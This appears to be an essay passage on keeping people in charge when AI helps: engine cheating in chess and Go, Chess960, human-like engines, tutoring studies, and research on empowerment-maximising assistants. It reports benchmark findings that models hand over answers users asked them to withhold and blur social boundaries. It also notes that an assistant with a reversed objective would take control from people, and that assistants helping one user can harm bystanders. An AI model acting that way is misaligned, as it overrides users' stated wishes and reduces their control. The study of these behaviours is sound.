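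People can also misjudge a strange result by noticing it first and working out its odds afterwards. In 2023 Vladimir Kramnik publicly questioned a run of online games in which the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46. Chess.com replied that it had found no cheating, and that a very strong player with tens of thousands of games should be expected to have such runs.

### The Metta and Niemann cases

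In early 2018, the referee of an online European team championship in Go accused the Italian player Carlo Metta of using an engine. According to Vazquez Nuñez in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, the accusers said that Metta's moves were too similar to those of the engine Leela, and much less similar when he played face to face. The organisers voided his results and banned him. But the accusers presented their analysis badly, other players objected that the evidence was circumstantial, and the Italian team cleared him on appeal.

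Vazquez Nuñez still believes that Metta used engines. As evidence, the teacher points out that Metta later won 25 of 26 games in the event and lost the other in front of a camera, while his face-to-face play did not improve. This is one teacher's opinion, not an official finding. Italy had also dropped to a lower league, so weaker opponents may explain some of the wins.

Vazquez Nuñez thinks the case made other organisers reluctant to accuse anyone. When a friend asked for a check on one child in a youth league, nearly all the children turned out to be using engines against each other. Chess sites are more willing to punish people based on an algorithm, and Vazquez Nuñez thinks this limits engine use.

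The best-known chess case began in September 2022, when Magnus Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament. Niemann admitted that he had used an engine in online games when he was younger, but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It had no concrete evidence that he had cheated in person, and Regan's analysis found none either. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. They settled in August 2023, when Chess.com readmitted him but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no decisive evidence of cheating in their game.

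Statistics could not settle that dispute, because a single game has too few moves to reveal anything but blatant cheating. Niemann's admissions that he had cheated in online games also made some people doubt his face-to-face win. Spectators who value a game because a person played it have to trust that a person did, so suspicion can spoil it for them even when the player is honest.

A ban on AI help lowers the quality of play, which matters little because nobody needs the better moves, but the searches, cameras and false accusations that come with it are real drawbacks. Most players would probably vote for a ban, including some who would break it when a position got difficult. The ban can survive competition as long as organisers enforce it, but it collapsed quickly in the youth league when they didn't. Cameras helped enforce it at important online Go tournaments, even though they were easy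 to evade.

### Shuffling the pieces

Players can obey the ban and still play engine moves they memorised at home. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a version of chess that makes this much harder. A random draw decides the order of the pieces on the back row, but the bishops must start on squares of opposite colours and the king must start between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's.

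The bishops can stand in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. The queen then has 6 free squares, and the knights can take 2 of the remaining 5 in 10 ways. The last three squares must hold a rook, the king and a rook, in that order. This gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions, hence the name Chess960. A professional who spends 100 hours preparing the usual starting position would need 96,000 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work, to prepare them all equally well.

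Chess960 has 960 starting positions, so memorised lines lose most of their value. The games aren't necessarily better, though, and players have to give up opening knowledge that many spent years acquiring and enjoy using. Some of the positions also give White a bigger advantage than usual. Shuffling the pieces doesn't stop players from using engines during the game, because engines play Chess960 superbly too.

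Carlsen has complained about how much preparation classical chess requires, and has helped promote a series of Chess960 tournaments. Most amateurs stick to ordinary chess. They have less to gain from switching, since their games usually leave memorised lines after a few moves. Within a Chess960 tournament, no player can get around the randomised start, because both sides get the same unfamiliar position. But the tournaments still have to compete with ordinary chess for players and sponsors.

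### Engines that play like people

Someone who wants a good game at midnight may have no human opponent, and an engine at full strength is no fun to play. Programmers used to weaken engines by making them play bad moves now and then, but those moves didn't feel much like human mistakes.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program similar in design to AlphaZero but trained to predict the move a human actually made instead of the best move. Its developers trained separate versions on players of different ratings. The lowest accuracy was 46 percent, when a version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Ordinary engines did no better than that at any level.

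Researchers have since built several successors. *Maia-2* (2024) uses one model for all levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues describe Maia-3, the most accurate of these on the standard test, in *Chessformer* (2026). They trained it on fast Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that every skill level counted equally. For each move, Maia-3 receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It gives every possible move a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the person chose.

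To represent a rating r, Maia-3 blends two lists of numbers that it learns in training, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

code for r = (1 − r/5000) × weak + (r/5000) × strong

A 1500-rated player is represented as 70 percent "weak" and 30 percent "strong", and a user can ask for an opponent at any level between the two.

Monroe and colleagues compared the programs on 884,049 positions from human games. The test leaves out the first ten moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves made when a player was short of time.

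| Program | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No program could reach 100 percent, because two people of the same strength often choose different moves, and the same person may choose differently on different days. A program with a higher score also isn't necessarily a more human opponent. Suppose 60 percent of players at some level find the right move in a position, and the other 40 percent all make the same mistake. A program that always plays the most likely move matches people 60 percent of the time and never makes the mistake. A program that picks randomly between the two moves in those proportions matches people only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, but makes the mistake as often as they do.

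*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes a similar problem with measuring style. Tuning Maia-2 to individual players raised its accuracy at predicting their moves by only 0.5 percent, which the paper takes as a sign that accuracy misses much of what makes a player distinctive. *UniMaia* (2026), a program that users can steer with written instructions, is therefore also scored on how much probability it gave to the human's move.

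None of these scores measures whether people enjoy the games or learn from them. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players who trained with early computers got worse at exploiting human blunders, and a program that blunders like a person might fix that. But Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on data that excluded moves made under time pressure, so it had little chance to learn the panicked mistakes that decide many fast games.

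A human-like chess engine plays below full strength, but its opponents don't want the extra strength. Beginners who are embarrassed to lose to people might well choose one without being encouraged to. Chess sites also have a commercial reason to offer good practice partners, so competition should favour the design. These engines could still reduce the number of people looking for a human game, and players who care that their opponent is a person would lose out if a site didn't label the programs.

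### Help that comes after an attempt

A tutor who gives answers too soon can keep a student from benefiting from an exercise. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutor based on the same model but instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. A third had only books and notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, each class had four 90-minute sessions.

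| | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot had relied on it too heavily. The hints prevented most of the harm. But students who had them learned no more than those with only books, despite doing more than twice as well in practice, so practice grades were a poor guide to learning.

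A chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani isolated the effect of being able to ask for help. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes how 216 chess club members trained at home for 12 weeks. Everyone got automatic tips at key moments, and half could also press a button for more help, including the best move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that players without the button improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent, and that a gap remained weeks later.

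At first the players seldom pressed the button, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four moves. Many knew this was bad for them, and one said that it "won't win me games against humans later on". They behaved much like the students at the Go school, but here a random draw decided who got the button, so differences in character can't explain the result. Strong players overused the button too. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the automatic tips helped.

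Even when AI feedback comes only after a game, its value depends on what people ask about. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 users of an online chess platform. People improved after getting AI feedback on their failures and got worse after getting it on their successes, but they were far more likely to ask about their successes. A site could correct for this by offering to analyse losses first.

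Other trials are more favourable to ordinary chatbots. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. They also enjoyed the work somewhat more.

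The benefit seemed to depend on what students used the AI for. Most asked it to explain things. About 9 percent of users had it write for them, and their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but this advantage was gone when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. This group was probably only about seven people. They also chose how to use the AI, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

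Experiments that randomly choose which learners to steer are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that tried to steer people away from having the AI do the work. Test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice reduced how often students pasted in questions but didn't improve their exam results.

AI tutors can also teach well when they are designed to teach. *StudentBench* (2026) found that they improved students' performance on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, as much as human tutors did. In the LearnLM Team's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in five British schools checked every message an AI drafted before any of the 165 students saw it. They approved 76.4 percent with almost no changes, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with human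 tutors alone. Checking every message takes time, but one tutor can still teach more students if checking is quicker than writing.

Withholding answers makes the immediate work slower and often worse. The Turkish tutor was an exception partly because teachers had given it correct solutions, and GPT-4 without them often got the problems wrong. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so a student who accepts only hints now gives up more marks on homework.

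Competition for marks could undermine designs that delay AI help. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a trial with 153 students, those who got AI help earlier scored 2.56 points higher on homework but no higher on the next exam, which they took without AI. If homework counts towards the final grade, a student who works alone is at a disadvantage. Schools can remove much of this pressure by grading only unaided work.

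Few learners seem likely to restrict their use of AI in the moment, but some might do so in advance. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who finds AI tempting and hard to resist. AI can leave this researcher worse off even if they never use it, because they have to keep resisting. Such a person would want a tutor that locks the answer until they have tried. In other cases in the model, AI leads people to learn more, so a lock shouldn't be compulsory for everyone.

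### Assistants that leave decisions to the user

Outside education, assistants can keep people in charge by asking questions or by leaving important decisions to them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how often 25 language models do such things. They define human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". They tested each of six behaviours with 500 messages, which one model wrote as imaginary users, and had another model grade the replies.

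| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be, for example, a romantic partner | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life choice | 39.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
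| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money | 42.1% |

Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for every fault. On the learning test, for example, a reply loses seven points for giving away the answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. The average score on this test was low even though the users had said explicitly that they didn't want the answer. Models typically explained the topic at length and then gave the answer.

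The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, asked clarifying questions much more often, scoring between 62 and 81 percent. But scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 percent for Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 percent for Claude 4 models. The newest models date from 2025, so even their results are old for this field.

Users don't always want the kind of reply that scores highly. Someone who asks an AI to choose between two jobs may have thought about it for weeks and want a straight recommendation. The 468 people who graded a sample of the replies often disagreed. Sturgeon and colleagues intend the scores for diagnosing problems and warn developers not to train models to maximise them.

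Questions take time, and few of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed explicitly asked to approve the result. If users reward the assistant that finishes first, companies will have a reason to make theirs ask less. A setting that users choose once, such as "never send anything without showing me", would take less time than repeated questions and be harder for companies to weaken.

### Maximising a person's empowerment

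An assistant could also try to help without working out what someone wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that it should increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much their actions can affect what happens next. The usual measure is the mutual information between a person's action A and the situation S that follows:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is how uncertain we are about the outcome before we know the person's action, and H(S | A) is how uncertain we remain once we know it. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The original definition of empowerment uses the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce. A later version, *effective empowerment*, uses the value produced by the choices the person actually makes.

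Suppose someone picks one of two doors, each half of the time.

| Where the doors lead | H(S) | H(S given A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each to its own room | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each to its own room three times in four, otherwise to the other | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 bits |
| Both to the same room | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

An assistant that repairs an unreliable door raises the person's empowerment from 0.19 bits to 1, without needing to know which room they prefer.

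In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant. Routine code is easy to predict, so a programmer who types it has little influence over what comes next. The assistant should write the routine part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To teach it where to stop, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in programs written by people. They then trained the assistant on the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

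Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3. The running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.73 and 0.22, so the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a small study, 14 of 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, but participants accepted a larger share of them and later deleted less of what they had accepted. These results are encouraging, but people don't always want to hand over the predictable parts of an activity. A beginner may need to practise them, and a knitter may like them best.

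A more serious problem is that the measure counts how many outcomes people can bring about, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. Choosing freely among 16 wallpapers scores 4 bits, while deciding whether to have an operation scores at most 1. Effective empowerment also gives a score of zero to someone who always picks the left door, even if the right one is open.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's own goal when pursuing that goal closes off others. For example, an assistant that tried to keep every option open could hinder someone who wanted to marry. The paper also notes that reversing one sign in the objective would make the assistant take control away from the person.

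Helping one person can weaken another, too. An assistant that books every good meeting room for a manager leaves the rest of the team with fewer choices. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this with an assistant, a user and a bystander on a grid of squares, where boxes could block people's way. They defined the harm as:

loss to bystander = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained one

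Depending on the conditions, training the assistant to help the user harmed the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the simulated environments. The baseline for comparison might be an assistant that acts at random. The simulated bystanders couldn't complain or move the box back, as real ones can, so the percentages don't carry over to offices.

Like other goals about results, empowerment leaves out process value. Someone whose robot builds any table on request scores highly, even if they wanted to build one by hand.

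A programming assistant that stops at each real choice is slower than one that writes the whole program without stopping, but the participants in Ellis and colleagues' study apparently thought the pauses worthwhile. The pauses saved them trouble because they had to correct the assistant's wrong guesses themselves. As agents make fewer wrong guesses, that advantage will shrink, and an employer who needs only a working program will have little reason to pay for the pauses. But someone writing a game as a hobby can keep the pauses for as long as they are fun.
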